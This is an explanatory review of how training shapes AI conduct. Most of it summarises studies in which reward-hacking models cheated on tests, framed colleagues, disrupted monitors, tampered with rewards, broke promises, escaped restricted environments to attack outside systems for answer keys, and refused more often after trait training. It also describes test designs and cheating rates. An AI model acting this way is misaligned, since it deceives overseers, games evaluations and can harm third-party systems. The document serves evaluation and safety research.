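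One advantage of the simple reward is that a car must drive to earn it. If separate rewards are added together, a car waiting at a green light may still earn points for being centred in its lane and facing the right way. The simple reward multiplies progress by a penalty, so a car that makes no progress earns nothing. Rewarding progress also gives feedback at every step and counts each stretch of road only once, so it resembles the safe potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues.

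CaRL's results don't show that simple rewards are always better. A route has a natural measure of progress that a half-finished legal memo or bug fix lacks. CaRL also received exact information about its surroundings from the simulator, so its results are weak evidence about driving from camera images. A simple reward also leaves more out, so passenger comfort and how well other drivers can predict the car need to be measured separately.

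### Robots and unfamiliar objects

Many recent robot policies build on a large model pretrained on images and language. A smaller action module turns the model's internal representation of the scene and the instruction into movements. Developers can fine-tune the whole policy or only the action module.

A November 2026 study compared tuning a robot's whole model with tuning only its action module. Tuning the whole model raised success by over 12 points in familiar settings but lowered it by 10.6 points on objects the robot had not seen. Tuning only the action module lowered success on unseen objects by 2.2 points. The likely explanation is that tuning the whole model on a small set of objects overwrites some of its general visual knowledge, which tuning only the action module leaves intact.

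The better choice depends on where the robot will work. If the gain is 12 points, a robot whose whole model is tuned performs worse than before once more than about 53% of the objects it handles are new. A factory robot that sorts the same 40 parts will rarely come near that, but a household robot might. The loss would not show up in an average over a test set with few new objects.

This result is compatible with *Simple Recipe Works*, which reported that robot models forget little when they learn one task after another through reinforcement learning. A robot could keep all its old skills and still become worse at handling an object that was never part of any task, such as an unfamiliar mug. Researchers should therefore vary the objects, backgrounds, instructions and starting positions separately when they test robots, and report a result for each.

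### What to record

Evaluators can only examine saved steps, and saving them takes few resources compared with repeating a long run. The following records let an evaluator check for most of the problems described above.

| Record | For an agent | For a car or robot | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action and the response to it | Commands, tool calls, error messages | Steering, braking, grip and sensor readings | Where a failure began |
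| The state before and after | Files and database entries | Positions of all objects | Side effects outside the task |
| Failed, repeated and reversed steps | Retries, restored files | Near misses, dropped objects | Errors hidden by recovery |
| Each part of the score | Tests, rubric items, penalties | Progress, collisions, comfort | Which part produced a gain |
| The final report | What the agent told the user | What the system logged as success | Claims that the record contradicts |

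The record should also include the model version, the prompt, the random seed and the available tools, so that someone else can repeat the attempt. With little extra work, evaluators can then calculate errors per 100 steps, the share of errors repaired, the share of tool calls that succeed, and the number of changes outside the task. Comparing these measures before and after training would show that the agent in the first table made three times as many mistakes even though it succeeded more often.

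### Choosing trajectories for people to read

Counts only cover problems that someone thought to count, so reviewers also need to read whole trajectories. The old and new models should attempt the same tasks, and reviewers should compare the attempts without knowing which model produced each attempt or how it scored.

Review starts with a random sample of trajectories, because only a random sample shows how common a fault is. If 60 random trajectories contain no example of a fault, it probably affects fewer than 5% of all trajectories. A reviewer must read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that affects 1% of trajectories. For rarer faults, it is more practical to search the full record automatically and have people read whatever the search flags.

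Successful and failed attempts both need attention. Wang, Lu and colleagues removed duplicate failures, then gave an automatic analyser a mixture of failed and successful attempts to find recurring errors such as choosing the wrong item or stopping too early. Human readers can do the same, provided they weight each group by its share of all attempts when estimating how common an error is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, and readers examine 30 successes and 30 failures. They find careless file changes in 6 of the successes and 15 of the failures. Pooling all 60 would give a rate of 35%, but the correct estimate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%.

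At least two people should read some of the same trajectories, since maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. Narrow questions such as "Did the agent change a file that the task did not require?" will get more consistent answers than broad ones such as "Was this good work?" In Barnett's study, annotators had to decide only whether one change fixed another, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

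After the random sample, readers should look for attempts where the measures conflict, either because a high outcome score comes with poor step scores or because success took many retries. They should also check the highest-scoring attempts, where any exploit of the reward, deliberate or not, is most likely to appear. None of these cases should count towards the estimated rates, because readers chose them for being unusual.

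## Testing whether misconduct learned in training spreads

The highest-scoring attempts may include cheating. A coding agent might have overwritten a failing test, or copied the expected output from a file it wasn't supposed to open. If training rewarded such attempts, reading them shows what the agent did on those tasks but not what it learnt from being rewarded.

It may have learnt only a kit of tricks, which it uses on tasks like the ones it trained on. It may have learnt to pursue whatever the grader rewards, where the grader is anything that scores its work, such as a program, a reward model or a person. Or it may have developed a bad character, and will deceive people or sabotage their work even when that earns nothing. Each outcome predicts misconduct in different places:

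| What the model learnt | Task with a familiar loophole | New task with a visible grader | No grader in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kit of tricks | Cheats | Rarely cheats | Behaves well |
| Pursuit of the grade | Cheats | Cheats | Behaves well |
| Bad character | Cheats | Cheats | Behaves badly |

There is evidence for all three, and the studies behind it differ in ways that partly explain why.

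### When cheating on tests led to wider misconduct

The worry that a narrow fault could spread so far began with supervised training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to respond with insecure code, and it then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. When they asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of misconduct. In that experiment, though, the model learned to write insecure code from ready-made examples rather than by discovering it through training on a reward.

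In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. They trained a model in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs where cheating was possible. The model knew about the cheats beforehand, from its instructions or from synthetic documents (invented articles and blog posts used as ordinary training text). Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that learning to cheat made the model far more prone to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

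The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, repeated the experiment in 2026 with four open models, two Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. The training tasks were programming-contest problems with three loopholes in the marking. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them, but all four models learnt to use them under most training settings. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes, and only the Olmo models then learnt to cheat.

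AISI tested the cheating models for misconduct with corrected versions of Anthropic's six tests. The table shows the rates for the models that had read the documents, with two training runs for each model size. The last row is calculated from the published rates.

| | Olmo 7B, run 1 | Olmo 7B, run 2 | Olmo 32B, run 1 | Olmo 32B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing a colleague | 65% | 39% | 25% | 15% |
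| Disrupting a monitor | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Questions about alignment | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Betley's general questions | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all six tests | 12.8% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Average without the colleague test | 2.4% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The averages imply that there was almost no misconduct in the two tests missing from the table. Most of the misconduct comes from one test, in which the model can falsely incriminate a colleague. The 65% rate in that test is alarming, but a model with a thoroughly bad character should also misbehave in the other five.

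AISI compared these models with controls that went through the same training with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was significantly worse than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its control had also become more prone to misconduct. Without that control, AISI might have attributed the whole rise to cheating. Olmo models may be less susceptible than GPT-4o to this kind of spread. When AISI fine-tuned the larger Olmo model on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done, its average rose by only about 4 points.

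### Frequent cheats that otherwise behaved well

In July 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported much less spread. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on varied coding environments that could be exploited, without telling the models about the loopholes. Some loopholes required different exploits on different tasks, so the models couldn't simply memorise one trick.

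Both models came to cheat habitually, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. They also cheated more on coding tests they hadn't trained on. In one of these tests, a model could cheat by using more processors than it was allowed to speed up a calculation, but the trained model found a different exploit that the researchers hadn't expected.

Yet on the six kinds of test that Anthropic had used, both models scored close to zero before and after training. The exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted a monitor, but it had also done that before training. The researchers then tried to provoke bad character by adding a prompt partway through training that forbade cheating in the strongest terms. They thought a model rewarded for defying the prompt might come to see itself as bad. Cheating dipped for a while and then recovered, and results on the conduct tests hardly changed.

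The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of exploits. In unfamiliar environments, the models usually tried the first exploit they generated and gave up if it failed. In one maze task, they could have found the file that defined the reward, but they seldom looked for it. When they did, they exploited it successfully. A model with a strong drive for reward would presumably have searched harder.

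Both models developed emergent misalignment when trained to imitate bad examples, so these results don't show that they are immune to it. The reinforcement learning may also have been too short, or too narrow, since nearly all of it was about software. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, the group found it harder than expected to produce cheating through reinforcement learning at all. It suspects this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in the group's supervised experiments.

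### A model that misbehaved where it could see a grader

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger experiment, in which it trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments that it knew to be exploitable. The aim was to approximate a real training run in which the company had made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

This model did far worse things than edit tests. In simulated security exercises, it escaped its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, in some cases after describing those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never attacked a system without authorisation.

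But when a test had no clear grader and misconduct offered no reward, the model appeared well behaved. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotaging research, or seeking reward beyond the task at hand, so ordinary conduct tests gave little hint that anything was wrong. This matches the table's prediction for pursuit of the grade. It also shows that a model seeking a high score can do severe harm, such as attacking someone's computer, without having a broadly bad character.

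Anthropic modelled some of these exercises on real events. Rogero describes a July 2026 event in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to cheat on the tests they were given. Anthropic tentatively concludes that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because an experiment on a deliberately mistrained Claude can't establish what happened in OpenAI's training.

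Experiments with supervised fine-tuning also suggest that training a model on minor cheating can lead to more serious cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. The model's rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where the hack did serious harm. Training only on tasks with no oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini changed less. However, all the tasks were synthetic and similarly structured, so the new tasks were close to the training tasks in form, if not in the harm involved.

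A flawed training environment can cause these problems even when the reward function is sound. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which the environment had flaws such as hidden correlations or shortcut signals that a model could exploit.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the four reinforcement-learning experiments.

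| | Starting models | Training tasks | Misconduct with no visible grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude | Production coding environments | Broad |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | Contest problems with three loopholes | Inconsistent, mostly in one test |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5 | Varied coding environments with many loopholes | Almost none |
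| Anthropic, 2026 | An Opus-sized Claude | 80 exploitable production environments | None found |

One possible explanation is that some of the models were told about the loopholes beforehand. Anthropic, in its 2025 experiment, and AISI both did this, while Redwood did not. If a model has read about cheating as a vice, rewarding it for cheating may teach it that it is the sort of model that has vices, whereas a model that finds a shortcut by chance may learn only the shortcut. Some evidence supports this. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that only discuss its tendency to cheat can make it cheat more or less often. Two of AISI's four models did worse on the conduct tests after reading the documents used in its experiment, before any reinforcement learning.

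But hints can't be the whole explanation. In AISI's experiments, the smaller Olmo model averaged 10% to 13% on the conduct tests after reading the documents, and about 4% in the published runs that put the hints in the prompt. The larger model averaged about 6% either way. Anthropic also got broad misconduct in 2025 using only hints in the prompt.

More variety in the training environments could either increase or reduce the spread of misconduct. A model that meets only three loopholes can memorise them, which should limit the spread, while more variety should force it to learn something general. Redwood's researchers expected this, but their results made them consider the reverse, that a few simple cheats lead a model to think of itself as a cheat, while dozens of different ones become mere techniques. Anthropic's 80 environments produced a general pursuit of reward but no broad bad character,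 which is compatible with both ideas. Anthropic's model was also probably more capable than the others. Finding an exploit in an unfamiliar system takes skill, so Redwood's models may have lacked the ability more than the inclination.

The conduct tests matter at least as much as the training. AISI and Redwood mostly used tests with no obvious grader, so a model that misbehaves only for a grade would pass them. Anthropic's 2026 exercises, by contrast, included an answer key that a model could benefit from stealing. Redwood's near-zero scores are therefore evidence against bad character, but they provide little evidence about how far the same models would go for a high score.

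AISI also found that the original judges, which worked well for Claude, counted gibberish, confusion and evasive answers from open models as misconduct, and it replaced them with a stricter one. Under the old judges, a training run that only made a model incoherent could seem to have made it misbehave more. Published results probably also overrepresent successful attempts to produce a malicious model, because failed attempts make less interesting papers.

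### Measuring reward-seeking with opposed beliefs

A model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically to one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two models apart, a tester has to create a conflict between the reward and the developer's wishes, and that conflict has to appear real to the model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present a way to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards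 good behaviour.

The method changes a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. One copy of the model is trained on thousands of invented papers, memos and news articles in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy is trained on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If the first writes many more comprehensions than the second, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'.

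Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the formula:

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature (comprehensions) and $\neg f$ is its opposite (loops). $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing party, so $\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model writes comprehensions when it believes the grader wants them and the opposing party doesn't. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero means the model follows neither party consistently, and a negative gap means it favours the opposing party.

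The test includes an opposing party because teaching the model a single belief would prove little. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions might start writing them because it assumes users like them too. In early trials with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

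Putting the preferences in the prompt would be much simpler, but capable models tend to recognise the conflict as a test, as some of those tested by Højmark and colleagues did. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. The test would have recorded this reward-seeking as loyalty to the user.

To compare results across tasks, they convert the rates into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 70% to 95% and one from 35% to 60% are both 25 points, but in log-odds the first is 2.1 and the second is 1.0.

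They checked the measure on copies of GPT-OSS-120b that they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party each time on a set of short Python tasks. They also tested Redwood's two cheating models. The average gap for GPT-OSS-120b grew from 33 points before it learnt to cheat to 86 afterwards, while Kimi's grew far less.

That result complicates the toolkit explanation. The GPT-OSS model made little effort to find unfamiliar exploits, but when it believed the grader would reward a particular action, it nearly always took that action. These findings are compatible because searching for a reward and following a known one are different abilities. In Redwood's own tests, too, the models took the highest-reward action when they came across it but rarely explored far enough to find it. A more capable or more persistent model with the same preferences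 might well find it.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They averaged results for three harmless points of coding style across 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everybody. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

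Coding style is harmless, so a further test put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then discovered that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want finished tasks.

| Promises broken | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
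|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents. Breaking the promise was its normal behaviour, and the belief that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest. The 9% would look like a success in an ordinary evaluation, but it depends entirely on a belief that could change. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

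The earlier version broke fewer promises under either belief than it had before reading any documents, probably because both sets contain a lot about honesty. The gap between the two rates is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone.

None of these versions of o3 had safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The trend also comes from a single training run, and it could reflect the model's growing awareness of being in training as much as stronger reward-seeking. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, since either would make the model's behaviour depend on what it expects the grader to reward. Apollo's trait selection decomposition may eventually help to separate such influences.

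### Selfishness without any cheating

These experiments all began with a loophole, but a model's conduct can also change when it maximises its score exactly as intended. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, by Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, showed this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Under commonly used payoffs, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

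Jiao and colleagues trained a language model to maximise its earnings against a cooperative opponent, and the model learnt to defect. They then tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on. One was the dictator game, in which a player decides how to divide a sum with someone who has no say. Another measured how much weight a person gives to other people's gains, and a third was a questionnaire on narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

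The model had broken no rule, so a search for cheating would have found nothing. What it learnt depended on the researchers' choice of opponent. Under the payoffs above, constant defection earns 50 points over ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates, compared with 30 for cooperating. Against an opponent who copies the other player's previous move, it earns only 14. A model trained for the same length of time against the copying opponent would make a good control, because it would show whether the selfishness comes from the rewarded strategy or from training on games in general.

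Rogero's review describes an odder example from OpenAI. A reward model built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. The models trained with it mentioned them more often, and their answers were used to train later models. Several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively. This was harmless, but it came about in the same way, with an incidental feature of high-scoring answers spreading well beyond its original setting.

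### How often current models cheat

Rates of cheating vary enormously between current models. Gray Swan, a security company, published results for 25 scenarios in December 2026, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the extremes:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
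| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Even the low rates add up over many tasks. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and at 4.1% the chance is 98%. However, most ordinary tasks offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to provide them. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that Gray Swan regards cheating on trivial tasks as a warning about cheating on more serious ones. The GPT-4.1 experiment gives that view some support.

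The rates depend heavily on the test. They are much higher on *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which covers ten categories of work, including mathematical research and office tasks. Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate at 11%, and the next lowest is 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Part of the difference may come from how *CheatBench* counts, since a software engineering task counts against a model if any recorded attempt at it involves cheating. A model that cheats in 10% of attempts and makes four attempts per task would have 34% of tasks counted against it. *CheatBench* also warns that a low score shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that the benchmark's designers had planned.

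AISI found cheating in its own security tests by every model it examined. Over 475 runs each, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend in cheating with capability and infers that training methods matter more. Rogero's survey of other studies is also inconclusive. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, while a third found the opposite. Comparing finished products can't show how much of the cheating reinforcement learning causes, because the products also differ in every other part of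 their training. A developer can measure this better by testing versions saved during a single training run, as Højmark and colleagues did.

### Running each test with and without a grader

If Anthropic's Opus-sized model behaved well whenever no grader was visible, it would have passed a conduct test that hides the grader. A test with an obvious grader can also give a misleading result if the grader seems to reward good conduct, as o3's 9% result shows. An evaluator therefore needs several versions of each conduct test that differ only in what the model can gain.

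Take the question of whether a coding agent reports its own work truthfully. In one version, a colleague asks which of its changes the agent has tested. In another, the instructions also mention an automatic scorer that checks the report for accuracy. In a third, the scorer gives a point for every change that the agent reports as tested. The honest answer is the same in all three. The rates of false reports might look like this:

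| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No grader mentioned | 2% | 3% |
| Grader rewards accurate reports | 1% | 1% |
| Grader rewards changes reported as tested | 4% | 22% |

Here the training taught the agent to lie when it gains from lying, which the first two rows would not have shown. If the training had given the agent a bad character, the figure in the first row would have risen too. To tell whether the agent is pursuing the grade or has only learned specific tricks, the evaluator should also include some tasks with loopholes the agent met in training and others with kinds of loopholes it has never seen. An agent that has only learned specific tricks will exploit the familiar loopholes and mostly leave the others alone.

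About 50 attempts before training and 50 after are usually enough to detect a rise from 4% to 22%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 of each, so a small change in the first row neither proves nor rules out a general tendency toward misconduct.

Hiding every sign of a test is hard. AISI found that telling its worst-behaved version of the larger Olmo model that it was being evaluated reduced misconduct more than telling it to behave well. In the monitor test, every answer whose reasoning mentioned being tested was well behaved. AISI isn't confident in these effects, because it tested only two models and the differences were small. Still, the version of the test without a grader should look like real work, and requests from actual users, with private details removed, work better than invented scenarios.

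The graded versions have the opposite problem, because a capable model may treat a scorer in the prompt as a trap. If a model passes these tests but its reasoning repeatedly mentions evaluators, the opposed-beliefs method is worth the extra work. It requires two additional fine-tuning runs for each pair of beliefs and access to the model's parameters, which a developer has and most outside testers don't.

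The saved record of an agent's actions is better evidence of cheating than the agent's own account or its written reasoning. When asked about their cheating, models in AISI's tests described it as wrong less than half the time, so evaluators shouldn't rely on self-reports. Written reasoning helps more but is incomplete. On one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models AISI tested often cheated without any reasoning about it.

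Finally, some of the tasks should be very hard, and a few should be impossible to complete honestly. According to Rogero, models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. AISI discovered this by accident when a faulty set-up made one of its security tests unsolvable. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, setting off a security alert.

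## Testing whether good conduct learned in training spreads

Rewarding misconduct in one setting sometimes makes a model misbehave in others, so good conduct might spread in the same way when it is rewarded. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in June 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of the data in a realistic reinforcement-learning run with conversations in which good character was rewarded, then tested the model on 53 evaluations of conduct that were not used in its training.

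### Fifteen traits in twelve subject areas

A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of a trait and a description of a subject area. The areas were art and music, business, creative writing, education, engineering, games, health, law and ethics, mathematics, AI research, national security, and scientific research. Each conversation had its own rubric and presented a situation where neither simply helping nor flatly refusing would be an adequate response.

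In one example, a user wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The change needs a firmware update, and most of the robots are busy. The rubric rewards choosing the lowest-risk option that works, limiting any update to a few robots on their chargers, explaining how to abort and undo it, and stating the remaining risk.

The baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computation, but only on standard data. The table shows both models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, in new conversations for the seven traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues tested directly.

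| Trait | What the rubric rewards | Baseline | Trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Claiming only what the evidence supports | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Metacognitive transparency | Showing assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Corrigibility | Accepting correction, oversight and shutdown | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Downside-aware planning | Spotting hazards early and keeping steps reversible | 0.37 | 0.58 |
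| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protecting the weaker party | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Preferring open criteria to prestige or dominance | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Universalizable fairness | Using standards that would look fair with the parties swapped | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Training covered eight other traits: protecting people's safety and dignity, patience about long-term effects, following the rules of a task, reading the user's situation, calm firmness in conflict, concise usefulness, initiative within limits, and exploring several options before choosing one.

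The experiment tests whether adding good conduct to the reward also improves conduct that the rubrics don't cover. Because this reward is far broader than a pass rate on unit tests, the experiment can't show that a gain on a narrow score also improves conduct.

### Results and controls

The trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of the 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, the model was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name those three evaluations, which is a serious omission, because a loss on one important safety test could outweigh several gains elsewhere.

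Three controls narrow down the cause. The first excluded health and science from the added conversations. The model still beat the baseline on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which use rubrics written by physicians, so extra practice on medical questions can't explain those gains.

The second control used only health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, with one significant decline and an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The added data included no practice on coding or the other subjects tested outside health, so such practice can't explain the gains.

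The third control kept the conversations from all twelve areas but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did under the trait rubrics. The gains therefore came from the reward rather than the choice of conversations.

These controls hold out subjects from training, but not traits. Training on health conversations can reward a model for admitting that it invented a citation, and an evaluation of deception in coding gives credit for similar behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat it as part of their hypothesis that conduct depends on a few underlying tendencies. A stricter experiment would leave truthfulness and closely related traits out of training, then test for deception.

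### Refusals, capability and luck

Some of the improvement came from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases where neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, and the average gain across all 20 was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain averaged 0.20 on the seven trait tests in the table above, but only 0.06 on the other 13. Scores changed by between −0.003 and +0.016 on four of those 13, which covered scheming, two kinds of deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Any larger gains on those four came from prompts that at least one model refused. Refusing may be the right response to such prompts, but it is a narrower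 change than becoming more honest.

The trained model also became more capable, solving 30.5% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. This is reassuring for developers who fear a trade-off between conduct and capability, but it is odd that training on conversations about fairness and caution should add seven points in programming. Better judgement may help with code, or one training run may have gone better than the other. The published error bars cover variation between test answers, not between training runs. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, since three runs with trait rewards improved and the one with the helpfulness reward did not. Still, repeated runs would show how much of the 9.1-point gain to expect next time.

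### Good conduct for the grader's sake

A reward-seeking model could produce many of the same results, because graders gave higher scores for honesty and care in every training conversation and do the same in most of the evaluations.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT-style traffic or user reports, so they look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain may be smaller because real requests offer fewer chances to misbehave and so leave less room for improvement, or because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

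The opposed-beliefs method from the o3 experiments could help show whether trait training taught the model mainly to please graders. That would be the case if the trained model kept its promises only when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A comment on the LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* warns that good behaviour motivated by reward will generalise badly. The trait-training results neither confirm nor refute this, because almost all the graders favoured good conduct.

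### Good examples that did not spread

Anthropic's experiments show that training for good conduct can improve a test score without improving conduct more widely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in simulated dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that better explained the assistant's choices reduced it to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit.

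Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives careful advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and did better on the wider audit. The quality of the answers mattered too. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of Claude's values), the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

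Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though the team reports similar effects when it used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Other supervised experiments also found that good conduct spread somewhat. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that narrow training on constitution-based examples made a model safer on categories of harm missing from those examples. However, the starting model had been trained only to be helpful, so it had plenty of room to improve.

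What a model was trained on beforehand also affects what it learns from good examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after training each on documents about a different specification of its values. The models could end up with different values. A developer therefore can't assume that a dataset of good conduct will have the same effect on another company's model.

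Even when models improve greatly on one family of tests, they still need to be tested on others. After progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found models altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them.

### How far tests of conduct agree

If good conduct were a single tendency, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, it nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the agreement between evaluations is weak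 but unlikely to be due to chance.

They also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. Agreement weakened but didn't vanish when they removed the part of each score that general capability could predict.

One reading of these numbers is that the evaluations share some underlying tendency, which makes it plausible that training one kind of good conduct would improve others. The other is that no single test can stand for the rest. Suppose that every test reflects the shared tendency equally, plus something of its own. If the average correlation is $\rho$, the average score on $k$ tests shares this fraction of its variation with the tendency:

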